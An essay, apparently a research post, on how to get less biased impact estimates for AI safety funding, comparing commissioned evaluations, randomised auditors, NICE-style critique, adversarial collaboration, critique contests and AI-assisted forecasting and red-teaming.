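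The bias is probably larger in AI safety than in health economics for estimates that try to put a value on a project's effect on catastrophic risk. It may be no larger for simpler claims that outsiders can check, such as how many of a course's graduates found jobs in the field. In either case, it would be a mistake to divide every estimate from an organisation with a stake in the result by 1.5 or 1.7, because those figures are averages from other fields and partly reflect better products or delivery rather than bias. They are a reason to expect an organisation's estimate of its own work to be too high, but the size of the error is uncertain enough that a donor should also give the estimate less weight.

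## Does hiring an outside evaluator make an estimate independent?

An organisation that expects donors to distrust its own figures can pay an outsider to produce them. AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme where newcomers work in teams on research projects, paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to assess its impact. Arb's estimate was favourable, but people disagreed about whether to trust it.

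### Four conversion rates from one set of data

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to count the participants who became AI safety researchers but would not have without the camp. They surveyed people from every camp and got 24 replies, about a tenth of all participants. They also traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, a method that does not depend on who answers a survey.

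Twenty-one of those 101 had no publications before the camp but later published on AI or AI safety, not counting work that grew out of their camp project. Holton and Yagudin set aside those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction. Four survey respondents called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody who didn't answer the survey, the total is four out of 249.

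The organisers had proposed annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year. For a given budget, the cost per new researcher then depends on the conversion rate.

| Evidence | Conversion rate | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 101 published for the first time | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
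| 8 of 101 plausibly changed direction | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| 4 of 249, counting non-respondents as zero | 1.6% | $37,400 | $187,000 |

The highest cost is about 65 times the lowest, even without accounting for how good the researchers are. The bottom row is also uncertain, because Holton and Yagudin write elsewhere that five respondents called the camp pivotal. Using that count would raise the lowest rate to 2 per cent and cut the highest cost to about $150,000.

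Holton and Yagudin thought 7.9 per cent the most reasonable conversion rate and adopted a range of 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. With the two budgets, the ends of that range give costs of $6,000, $12,000, $30,000 and $60,000 per researcher. Their summary reports only the middle two, which pair the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. That pairing would make sense if extra money raised the conversion rate, perhaps through stipends, but they offer no evidence that it does.

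The choice of range affects the conclusion. Holton and Yagudin estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that supporting someone for a year of training costs about $53,000. The camp looks clearly cheaper than that at $12,000 to $30,000, but not at $60,000.

Several of their other choices were unfavourable to the client. They chose not to use the 20.8 per cent figure, which they could have presented as optimistic. They gave the camp no credit for helping established researchers. When they compared the cost of producing a new researcher with that of paying an existing one for a year, they put the former at about $40,000, above their own summary range. Holton had expected nearly all the participants to be heading into the field anyway, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp.

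However, Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp did no harm and that more AI safety research is good. The organisers, who were their client, do not fully share the second assumption. The assessment lists an alumnus who joined OpenAI's alignment team among the successful careers, but the organisers wrote in a later funding appeal that they consider jobs at OpenAI net negative. The assessment also has no comparison group, so some of the eight might have changed direction without the camp.

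Joel Becker, a reader, soon pointed out a bigger problem in a related figure. Holton's 333 QARYs per $1 million did not account for two features of the Center for AI Safety's models, the low weight for engineers and the 20 per cent discount, which makes even an endless career worth only about five years. Holton recalculated within half an hour and got about 75, adding that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve that. With both corrections, the original figure was about nine times too high by the standards of the models it was meant to match.

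### The evaluator's ties to the client

Arb disclosed in a note on the assessment that its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. Leech left the work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but Yagudin is a co-author. The two directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft before publication.

Leech also appears in the assessment as an example of "a typical AIS researcher produced by AISC". AI Safety Camp's appeal for the eleventh camp names Arb Research first among the organisations that came out of camp conversations. Arb was therefore counting its directors' careers and its own existence among the possible benefits of the programme it was assessing. Lucius Bushnaq, whom Holton and Yagudin rate as probably the most impactful survey respondent, donated €5,000 to keep the camp going.

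AI Safety Camp soon used the estimate in a fundraising appeal. The organisers needed at least $28,000 to run another camp and had offers of $7,000. They quoted $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher as a "preliminary result", but left out the wider range and the conversion rate behind it. One reader combined this figure with an alumnus's guess that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, which would mean that MATS spends $600,000 to $1.5 million per researcher. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, explained that the guess probably referred to cost per participant, which was only $600 to $3,000 at the camp.

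### Would a bad result have come out?

One critic of the arrangement argued that people very rarely make strong public criticisms of whoever is paying them, even when they aim to be independent. Neither this critic nor the others accused Arb of changing a number. The organisers replied that this was a single job and that Arb was unlikely to get more money from them whatever it reported. The critic thought this helped only a little, because people feel indebted to a client, they expect to meet again in a small field, and future clients also read the report. A long record of paid reports that looked neutral would have changed the critic's mind.

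The organisers said they had asked for an honest evaluation, had not tried to influence it, and would not have wanted a bad finding hidden. They had been too short of staff to follow up their alumni properly, and they commissioned Arb largely to test their own belief that the camp worked. They accepted that outsiders could not know whether any of this was true. Remmelt Ellen, the other organiser, told readers to be sceptical of the report and to look for unsound premises.

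Both sides could be right, since the organisers were describing their intentions and the critic was describing how evaluators usually behave. The disagreement is about what Arb would have written if only one of the 101 participants had changed direction, and a single favourable report can't settle that. A firm that had published ten commissioned assessments, three of them damning, would have given readers some evidence that it was willing to report poor results.

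A client can also decide whether a finished report is published. One grantmaker, explaining why so few retrospective evaluations of grants were public, wrote that the fund had commissioned some but had been unhappy with the results. Without seeing those evaluations, readers can't tell whether the work was poor or the findings were unwelcome. A client who wants to be believed should therefore promise, before the work starts, that the evaluator may publish whatever it finds.

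At least one important funder was more concerned about how the camp had changed than about Arb's independence. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended against funding it because the project leads seemed markedly weaker than in earlier years. He had been happy with the fund's grants to past camps but didn't think their record was a good guide to later ones. Arb had traced participants from the fourth to the sixth camps, while donors were deciding whether to pay for the tenth, and any evaluator would have faced that gap, however independent.

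The organisers said a second report from Arb would ask the camp's most successful alumni how much the camp had mattered to them. It seems that neither this report nor any later study repeating the count of new researchers has appeared. An older account, *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, is by an independent alignment researcher who interviewed participants and mentors and wasn't hired by the camp. The researcher called the camp "really cool" but thought that what it was good for depended on the details.

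Donors have had to decide based on other evidence. The appeal for the eleventh AI Safety Camp relied on testimonials, a list of 43 jobs that alumni had taken and $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. Austin Chen made a small donation, but wrote that he was mostly deferring to what he had read online and was confused about why other donors weren't more interested. For the twelfth camp, the Survival and Flourishing Fund committed to doubling donations until the end of March 2026, with up to $90,000 left to give. The match shows that a funder had confidence in the camp, but it isn't a new measurement of the camp's impact.

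### When factories could no longer choose their auditors

Economists have tested whether evaluators report differently when the client neither chooses nor pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random:

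- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random fifth of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

The other factories kept the old system. They reported paying their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it cost to take all the required readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

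Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, an important air pollutant. The colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges'.

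Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

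About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system influenced the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

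Gujarat's old audit system had the kind of safeguards people often propose for evaluators. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Those rules were not enough while the factory still chose the auditor.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, auditors could still win customers through a reputation for leniency, and if no one checked their work, they could collect a higher fee and still report inaccurately.

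Gujarat adopted the main changes in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the new scheme includes random assignment, a fee set in advance and re-checks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software now assigns the auditors and that factories pay the fixed cost. Both organisations have a stake in the scheme's success, since 3ie supported the experiment and the researchers who ran it belong to J-PAL's network. If the scheme works as they describe, whether the factory can choose the auditor or bargain over the fee matters more than whose money pays the auditor.

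### What would transfer to AI safety?

A central pool of funding would be the easiest part to copy. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose one for safety tests of AI models in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. AI companies would contribute around 0.05 per cent of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI, and the fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period.

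Funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Spending the same percentage, 0.05 per cent, on charity evaluation would provide $925,000, enough for 92 assessments a year at Arb's fee. If a thorough assessment cost five times as much, the money would still pay for 18, enough to cover all 17 talent programmes that Thomas-Walters audited.

Assigning evaluators would be harder. Someone would have to keep a list of qualified people, remove those with ties to the programme and draw a name from the rest. The rule on ties would have excluded Yagudin and Leech from evaluating AI Safety Camp. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and AI safety has nowhere near that many evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would also suit AI safety.

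Programmes could choose from more evaluators if they split the work. Tracing 101 careers takes patience and a consistent rule for what counts, and an evaluator from health or education could do it. Judging the quality of the resulting research requires someone who knows the field and therefore probably knows the people in it. If different people did the two jobs, a donor who distrusted the insiders' quality ratings could still use the outsider's count.

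Re-checks would work for only part of an AI safety estimate. Nobody can observe what a researcher would have done without the camp, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions twice. But a second evaluator could repeat the step where Holton and Yagudin narrowed 21 people to eight, using the same career histories without seeing the first answer. If only five seemed to have changed direction, the cost per researcher would rise by 60 per cent. Ajeya Cotra's follow-up of the career changes claimed by 80,000 Hours was a re-check of this kind.

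Paying evaluators a bonus for matching the second opinion on a judgement like this would be a mistake. The colleges in Gujarat could measure with instruments, but two AI safety evaluators who both overrated training programmes would agree with each other and both collect the bonus. A bonus makes more sense for facts that someone can look up, such as whether an alumnus works where the programme says.

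Another reason to expect a smaller improvement than in Gujarat is that impact estimates can depend on judgement. Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have reported readings they hadn't taken, and they could stop as soon as honest reporting earned them more. Holton and Yagudin published the counts behind several defensible conversion rates and chose among them. Changing who pays would remove a reason to choose the rate the client prefers, but an evaluator who already believes in the programme would still find the higher rates more plausible.

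A shared pool would help avoid double counting, since separate evaluators can each count the same success even if they are all honest. By one account, different groups at the World Health Organization in the 1990s each estimated deaths from the diseases they covered, and a staff member noticed that the estimates for the four biggest killers in one poor country added up to more than the country's total deaths. A new project outside the organisation corrected the figures.

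Separate evaluations of AI safety programmes could easily count the same researcher twice, since people often attend several programmes. One commenter on Arb's assessment had started at AI Safety Camp, taken another course alongside it and then attended MATS. Suppose a researcher needed both a camp that spent $30,000 to produce one researcher and a fellowship that spent $50,000. Evaluators working separately would each correctly report that the researcher wouldn't have entered the field without their client. But together the programmes spent $80,000 to produce one researcher. A donor deciding whether to support the whole sequence needs the $80,000 figure, and an evaluator who covers several programmes is more likely to find it.

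### Evaluators whom the programmes don't hire

Giving What We Can (GWWC) decides for itself which grantmakers and charity evaluators to examine, partly based on where its donors already give, and it publishes unwelcome verdicts. In response to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), Animal Charity Evaluators wrote that it was disappointed by the decision not to rely on its charity recommendations. But Animal Charity Evaluators had also changed its grants programme after criticism the year before, and the revised programme passed.

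Giving What We Can's coverage of AI safety is thin and not entirely independent. In 2023, it evaluated two funds that work on catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. It disclosed a conflict of interest over the second, because it had started that fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants and written the fund's publicity. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) lists new evaluations of both funds among the organization's next priorities, though the Long-Term Future Fund is now closing. Giving What We Can also evaluates whether a grantmaker deserves trust, so a donor who wants to know what a particular training course achieved has to look elsewhere.

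The database grantmaking.ai comes closer to judging individual projects. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, says that the donor behind it, Anton Makiievskyi, brought the team together and paid for the first round of grants. Gavin Leech of Arb, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed applications for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks also set aside $100,000 for the best outside commenters to give away, as a reward for evaluating other people's projects.

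The applicants neither chose nor paid these reviewers, so the reviewers had less reason to flatter them than a hired consultant would. But the reviewers did have ties to the field. Kidd runs a programme whose alumni are natural applicants for small research grants. All three have recommended grants through Manifund, which also distributed the money for this round. Manifund lists Kidd as giving $10,000 and Leech as giving $5,000 to the same project, Apart Research.

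The reviewers could also see one another's scores. A commenter warned that they might anchor on the first opinions or on well-known names, and suggested collecting everyone's views privately before the discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for this round. Three reviewers who read each other's scores before giving their own provide a donor with less information than three who score separately, even if none of them has a conflict of interest.

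Publishing criticism has also been difficult. In April, Brooks promised that all applications, reviews and funding decisions would be public. Asked about the risks, he said that public criticism could harm people and projects, and that the site might show negative comments only to verified funders. By June the applications were "mostly public", and donors could ask for access to private comments from reviewers. Keeping comments private may well make reviews franker, but it also makes the public more likely to see praise than criticism, as with estimates that organisations publish themselves.

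### When one funder pays both sides

Evaluators who are paid from a pool instead of by the programme don't depend on the programme for money, but they may still depend on its funder. Coefficient Giving expects to provide a little over half of the money for AI safety in 2026. If funders paid into a pool in proportion to their grants, Coefficient Giving would pay for more than half of each evaluation, including evaluations of projects its own staff chose. An evaluator who found that those projects had achieved little would be criticising the judgement of the pool's largest contributor.

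A donor with a single programme can avoid this more easily than the field as a whole. For instance, Makiievskyi could pay for a review of projects that Coefficient Giving supports, and Coefficient Giving could pay for a review of the grants from Makiievskyi's round. Each would have less reason to want a flattering review of the other's choices, although they might both believe that AI safety work is valuable and might want to stay on good terms.

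For a larger pool, the funders could commit several years of money at the start and give up all control over who does the evaluations and whether the results are published. Evaluators then couldn't lose their next assignment over a harsh report. The report could still hurt their prospects later, because most people qualified to do this work will at some point want a grant or a job in AI safety, and Coefficient Giving will often fund it.

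## Can critics and forecasters produce better estimates?

AI safety is a small field, so nearly everyone qualified to judge a project has some tie to it. A funder can use adversarial estimation instead of searching for neutral people. In this approach, people who want or expect different answers test the same estimate or build one together.

### A company's model and its critics

When NICE assesses a treatment for England's health service, it lets the interested party make the first estimate and then pays someone to attack it. A typical appraisal has four steps:

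1. The company submits its evidence and an economic model that gives a cost per QALY.
2. An academic group criticises the submission, changes assumptions in the company's model and reruns it.
3. A committee considers both sides' figures and usually publishes a draft decision.
4. The company can reply with new analyses or a lower price. The academic group checks the reply and the committee decides.

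*Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer*, one academic group's account of an appraisal, adds that the group also looks for evidence and interpretations the company left out. The committee compares the result with a threshold. NICE raised this threshold in 2026 to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, according to *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*.

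*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler, Hill-McManus and six co-authors, 2017) examined 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In 93 of them, the academic group calculated at least one new cost per QALY. The group corrected an error in about a third of those 93 reports and changed something it considered a matter of judgement in 89 per cent.

Changing the judgements behind an estimate can affect it far more than correcting its arithmetic. In an appraisal of the cancer drug pemetrexed, correcting an arithmetic mistake raised the company's figure from £33,732 to £33,817, while all the academic group's changes together raised it to £47,239.

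Committees often side with the critics at first. In 81 draft decisions, they preferred the academic group's figure 36 per cent of the time and the company's 11 per cent. In most of the rest, they named no preferred figure. By the final decisions, after many companies had submitted new analyses and some had cut their prices, the shares were nearly equal, at 27 and 23 per cent. For rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes, the company submitted a figure of £18,883. The academic group ran 21 analyses and got figures as high as £62,568, which the committee initially thought possible. After further work, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500.

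*Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* (Ball, Levine and colleagues, 2022) compared decisions on 36 uses of cancer drugs. The estimates companies submitted to NICE averaged about $66,000 per QALY, and the re-analyses averaged $113,000. In Canada, the averages were $110,000 and $201,000. Re-analysis therefore raised the estimates by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8, somewhat more than the factor of about 1.5 separating industry-sponsored from other published analyses. NICE withheld the QALY figures in 42 per cent of these appraisals, so its averages may leave out some treatments.

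Academics whose job is to find weaknesses can overcorrect, so a higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, makes this complaint in *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025). In 46 of 78 recent appraisals, companies reported that the committee's figure was closer to the academic group's than to their own. The share rose from 55 to 70 per cent in a year, which the ABPI takes as a sign that committees are becoming too cautious. Its members would benefit from less caution. But Carroll and colleagues, who called the academic groups highly influential, included researchers from two teams that had done nearly a third of the appraisals they studied. Neither source compares the figures with what the treatments eventually cost and achieved.

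The company also keeps the advantage of submitting its estimate first. *Inside the 'Black Box' of Pharmaceuticalisation*, a critical study of NICE, points out that an older procedure gave academics time to build their own analyses, while the faster one limited them to reviewing the company's. A critic who edits someone else's model may never question its structure. A company that expects critics to raise its figure by a factor of 1.7 also has a reason to submit a lower one.

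An AI safety funder could copy the procedure by requiring a model with every large application and paying a critic to rework it. The critic might often not be able to give a better number. iMTA (2025), a Dutch health economics institute, explains that a NICE reviewer may decline to give a preferred figure when the evidence can't resolve the main uncertainties, because readers could mistake it for a reliable one. The critic can still show which assumptions the result depends on, such as the counterfactual share for a training course, and let the funder decide which values are more plausible.

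### Opponents who work together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that the usual academic dispute, in which each side publishes criticisms of the other, rarely changes anyone's mind. The argument over political bias in the immigration experiment went much like this. Kahneman proposed adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on what evidence would bear on their disagreement, then jointly gather it and publish the result.

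Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI risk debate it with 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

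The table applies each group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 to the earlier $1 million project, which removes one ten-thousandth of the risk.

| Group | Probability at the start | Probability at the end | Cost per microdoom, start | Cost per microdoom, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | $10 million | $8.3 million |

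Eight weeks of work narrowed the gap between the two estimates from a factor of 250 to about 167. This narrowing overstates the effect of the discussion, since many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the concerned group's main point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The two groups also agreed on more than one might expect from their headline numbers. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90 per cent. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction,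 a large fall in population or widespread misery.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed mainly about speed and about what counts as evidence. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also gave less weight to long theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

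Near-term evidence may not resolve much of the disagreement either. The participants expected one of their best cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap when it resolves in 2030. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

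One commenter thought the sceptical superforecasters' refusal to change their estimates was strong evidence against the concerned group's case. The commenter argued that the concerned participants had a lot to lose by changing their minds, because their work is among the most important in the world if AI is as dangerous as they believe. The superforecasters could have raised their estimates to 2 or 3 per cent and lost little personally. The point about stakes is fair, but it can't show which group is right, and forecasters with a good record may also dislike abandoning the habits that earned it.

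The 167-fold gap between the groups is less of a problem than it seems for a donor who can't choose between them. A donor who trusts them equally should use a probability of about 10 per cent, which makes the project's cost about $100,000 per microdoom, only twice the concerned group's figure. Giving the concerned group one-tenth of the weight lowers the probability to about 2.1 per cent and raises the cost to $474,000. In both cases, the result would barely change if the sceptics' probability were 0.012 per cent instead of 0.12 per cent, so it depends almost entirely on how much the donor trusts the concerned group.

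Adversarial collaboration could achieve more on inputs that are observable within a few years. A training programme and a sceptic could agree, before seeing the data, to compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. They could also agree on which jobs count and when to check. They could then publish the programme's effect as a share of the risk and let each donor supply their own probability of that risk.

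### Paying for criticism

Both procedures need a chosen opponent, whereas GiveWell's *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) invited anyone to find flaws in its work by the end of October. GiveWell received 49 entries that met its rules and paid for all of them.

| Prize | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
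| Honourable mention | 8 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Participation | 39 | $500 | $19,500 |
| Earlier critique that inspired the contest | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The total, $119,500, would have paid for about twelve assessments at the fee AI Safety Camp paid Arb. GiveWell found 100 separate suggestions in the entries and assigned a researcher to track them. It expected one first-place entry, on chlorinating drinking water, to change the estimated cost-effectiveness of a water programme by very roughly 5 to 10 per cent. It thought the contest might lead it to shift money between programmes but probably not to add or remove a recommended charity.

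The critique that inspired the contest had a clearer effect. In *Deworming and decay*, McGuire, Dupret and Plant (2022) objected to GiveWell's assumption that treating children for parasitic worms raises their adult income by a constant amount for 40 years. They argued that the benefit fades, and first calculated that this cut the programme's cost-effectiveness by 60 to 70 per cent. GiveWell replied that the benefit should start from a higher level. The critics called this reasonable and reduced their figure to 10 to 30 per cent. GiveWell (2023) reports that its estimates fell by 10 to 12 per cent when it changed its model in April 2023.

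The critics were right about the flaw, but their first figure overstated its effect several times over. A donor who read only the critique or only the original model would have been misled. GiveWell still thought the correction would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding, far more than the contest cost.

In the other first-place entry, Noah Haber argued that the optimizer's curse leads GiveWell to favour programmes with the weakest evidence. He recommended ranking programmes by a deliberately cautious figure, such as one that GiveWell is 80 per cent confident the true value exceeds. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) rejected this rule because GiveWell already reduces doubtful inputs, so a second penalty would count the same doubt twice. For example, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on income by 87 per cent.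 GiveWell admitted that it could not know which approach was more accurate, since nobody observes the true values.

GiveWell did accept that it should show its uncertainty. In an example for bed nets in Uganda, it gave a best guess of 18 times the value of giving cash, with a range from 7 to 27. By mid-2024 it had not added such ranges to the published analyses of its main charities, though one of its researchers agreed that it should add them.

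GiveWell chose the judges and decided which criticisms to act on, so a contest leaves control with the estimator, who has a stake in the result. A contest also works only on published estimates, because critics need a model to criticise. But a $20,000 prize might persuade a few of the sceptics who lost interest in AI safety to write down their objections.

### Forecasts made before the result

A critic can show that an estimate rests on a guess, but a forecast can be checked against the outcome. GiveWell has invited the public to forecast the results of its grants. One question was whether a programme in Andhra Pradesh, India, would be supplying chlorinated water to at least 5.8 million people at the end of its fourth year.

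In August 2026, the company behind an AI forecasting tool published a more ambitious exercise that also tried to estimate what a donor's money would change. The company compiled 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking funding at the end of July and, for each, chose one way an outside body might take up the work. The tool then estimated the chance of that happening by the end of 2028 if a donor gave none, part or all of the money requested.

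| Project | Outcome forecast | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full request | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |
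| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Official proceedings cite journalism it supported twice | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 points |

The forecast with no donation supplies the counterfactual:

impact per dollar = value of the outcome × (chance with the donation − chance without it) ÷ donation

It allows for the possibility that other donors may fund the project instead. This may be why the donation makes so little difference to Timaeus, which was already merging into an organisation with $160 million.

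A forecaster has to estimate how the same project would do with and without the donor's money. Comparing projects the donor funds with projects the donor rejects would give the wrong answer. Suppose strong projects succeed 60 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent, whether or not they get the money. If a careful donor funds only the strong ones, funded projects will succeed 40 percentage points more often than rejected ones, even though the donations achieved nothing.

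Only one of those forecasts can be checked against what happens. If a donor gives ControlAI the full $1 million and 250 parliamentarians sign, nobody will learn whether they would have signed without the donation. A forecaster who wanted the donation to look valuable could lower the 39 per cent to 20 without any result contradicting it.

Checking all 18 projects together wouldn't help much. The forecasts imply that about 5.9 of the outcomes will happen if the donor funds none of the projects, and about 8.5 if the donor funds them all. But if the outcomes are independent, luck would typically move the second total up or down by about two, so a total of seven would be consistent with either case. A funder could measure the effect properly by using a lottery to choose which of several equally good proposals to support. A four-in-five chance of detecting an average gain as large as the one forecast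 here, about 14 percentage points, would require roughly 180 funded proposals and 180 unfunded ones.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the forecast. Suppose a campaign expects 200 signatures without a donation and 300 with it, and either total could easily be off by 100 (one standard deviation). The donation raises the chance of reaching 250 signatures from 31 to 69 per cent, a gain of 38 points. It raises the chance of reaching 50, or of reaching 450, by only 6 points, although the expected increase is still 100 signatures. Similarly, the gain for Tarbell may be only 3 points because two citations was too easy a target.

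Public uptake is also a better measure of some kinds of work than others. A campaign that collects politicians' names can produce a documented result by 2028 more easily than a researcher with a ten-year agenda or an adviser who works in private. The company left out the venue Mox and the Doom Debates channel because the question did not fit them. Outcomes that do count as uptake can also vary in their effects. For example, a parliamentarian's signature on a statement may lead to a law or have no effect. The company warned that, because the outcomes differ in importance, neither the total gain nor the gain per dollar ranks the projects by impact.

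Someone who doesn't know which projects a donor favours could limit this freedom by choosing the outcomes before anyone makes a forecast, preferably with several thresholds rather than one.

### AI models as critics and forecasters

For each proposal, the forecasting tool ran an average of 78 searches and read 39 pages, which would take a person days. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how GiveWell tested AI models as critics of its own research from May to September 2025. Staff gave a model the relevant documents and a summary of the academic literature. They told it to think of 20 to 30 objections, discard those already in the documents and return the best 15. The process took staff about 75 minutes per topic.

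About 15 per cent of the objections were useful. One of the better ones was that malnourished children enter a treatment programme when their weight is unusually low, so some would gain weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate. But the models' output also contained invented evidence, including focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, and figures with no sound basis, such as an objection cutting cost-effectiveness by 15 to 25 per cent. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30 per cent of objections were useful.

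GiveWell's Brendan Phillips later reported that a system of several AI agents working together did better, and he expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. The models in the original test are now more than a year old, so current models would probably succeed more often.

GiveWell didn't test whether describing the same project favourably or unfavourably changes a model's answer. In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, an outside developer claims better results from a different design and argues that the framing of the question matters much more than the choice of model. A commenter asked how anyone could tell, since the developer had apparently also used a different company's model. The developer replied that any decent model would have done the same, but changing the design and the model together can't show which one mattered.

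The framing of a prompt clearly affects the task a model performs. A model told to return 15 objections will return 15 whether the project is excellent or poor, so the number of objections is not evidence of the project's quality.

The documents given to a model can also affect which objections it reports. In GiveWell's review of water chlorination, staff already knew about three of the model's four useful objections but hadn't included them in the material. GiveWell reasonably took this as a sign that the model could find real problems. It also suggests that if a model discards any objection the documents already mention, an applicant could keep a serious weakness off the list by briefly raising and dismissing it.

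A forecaster that searches the web can be biased in a different way, because much of the public information about a small project comes from the project itself. The company that made the 18 forecasts did not contact applicants, so they could not lobby it privately, but it had to rely on what they had chosen to publish. Applicants who know that a model will read their websites have a reason to tailor them to it. The model's developer may also have a stake in the forecasts, since some AI safety groups campaign for limits on AI companies.

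A funder could test for these effects at little expense. It could give a model the same proposal with a neutral description, the applicant's description and a critic's description, then repeat the test without the applicant's web pages. If the estimated chance of success moved from 40 to 60 per cent, the funder would know that the estimate depended heavily on the presentation. Running one model a hundred times would not help, because every run could share the same bias.

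The low cost of generating estimates with an AI model also makes selective publication easier. An organisation that generates 20 estimates, each with errors of a factor of three, and publishes only the highest will typically report a figure nearly eight times too high. Publishing the prompt and the number of runs would make this harder, as would letting the funder run the model. Manifund used an AI model to rank its past grants and published the whole ranking, which made the results easier to check.

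### Choosing a procedure

These ratings are judgements based on the examples above.

| Procedure | Cost | Resistance to bent inputs | Resistance to selective publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission and critique | High: specialists rework each model | Good where evidence can settle the input | Good if the funder makes submission compulsory |
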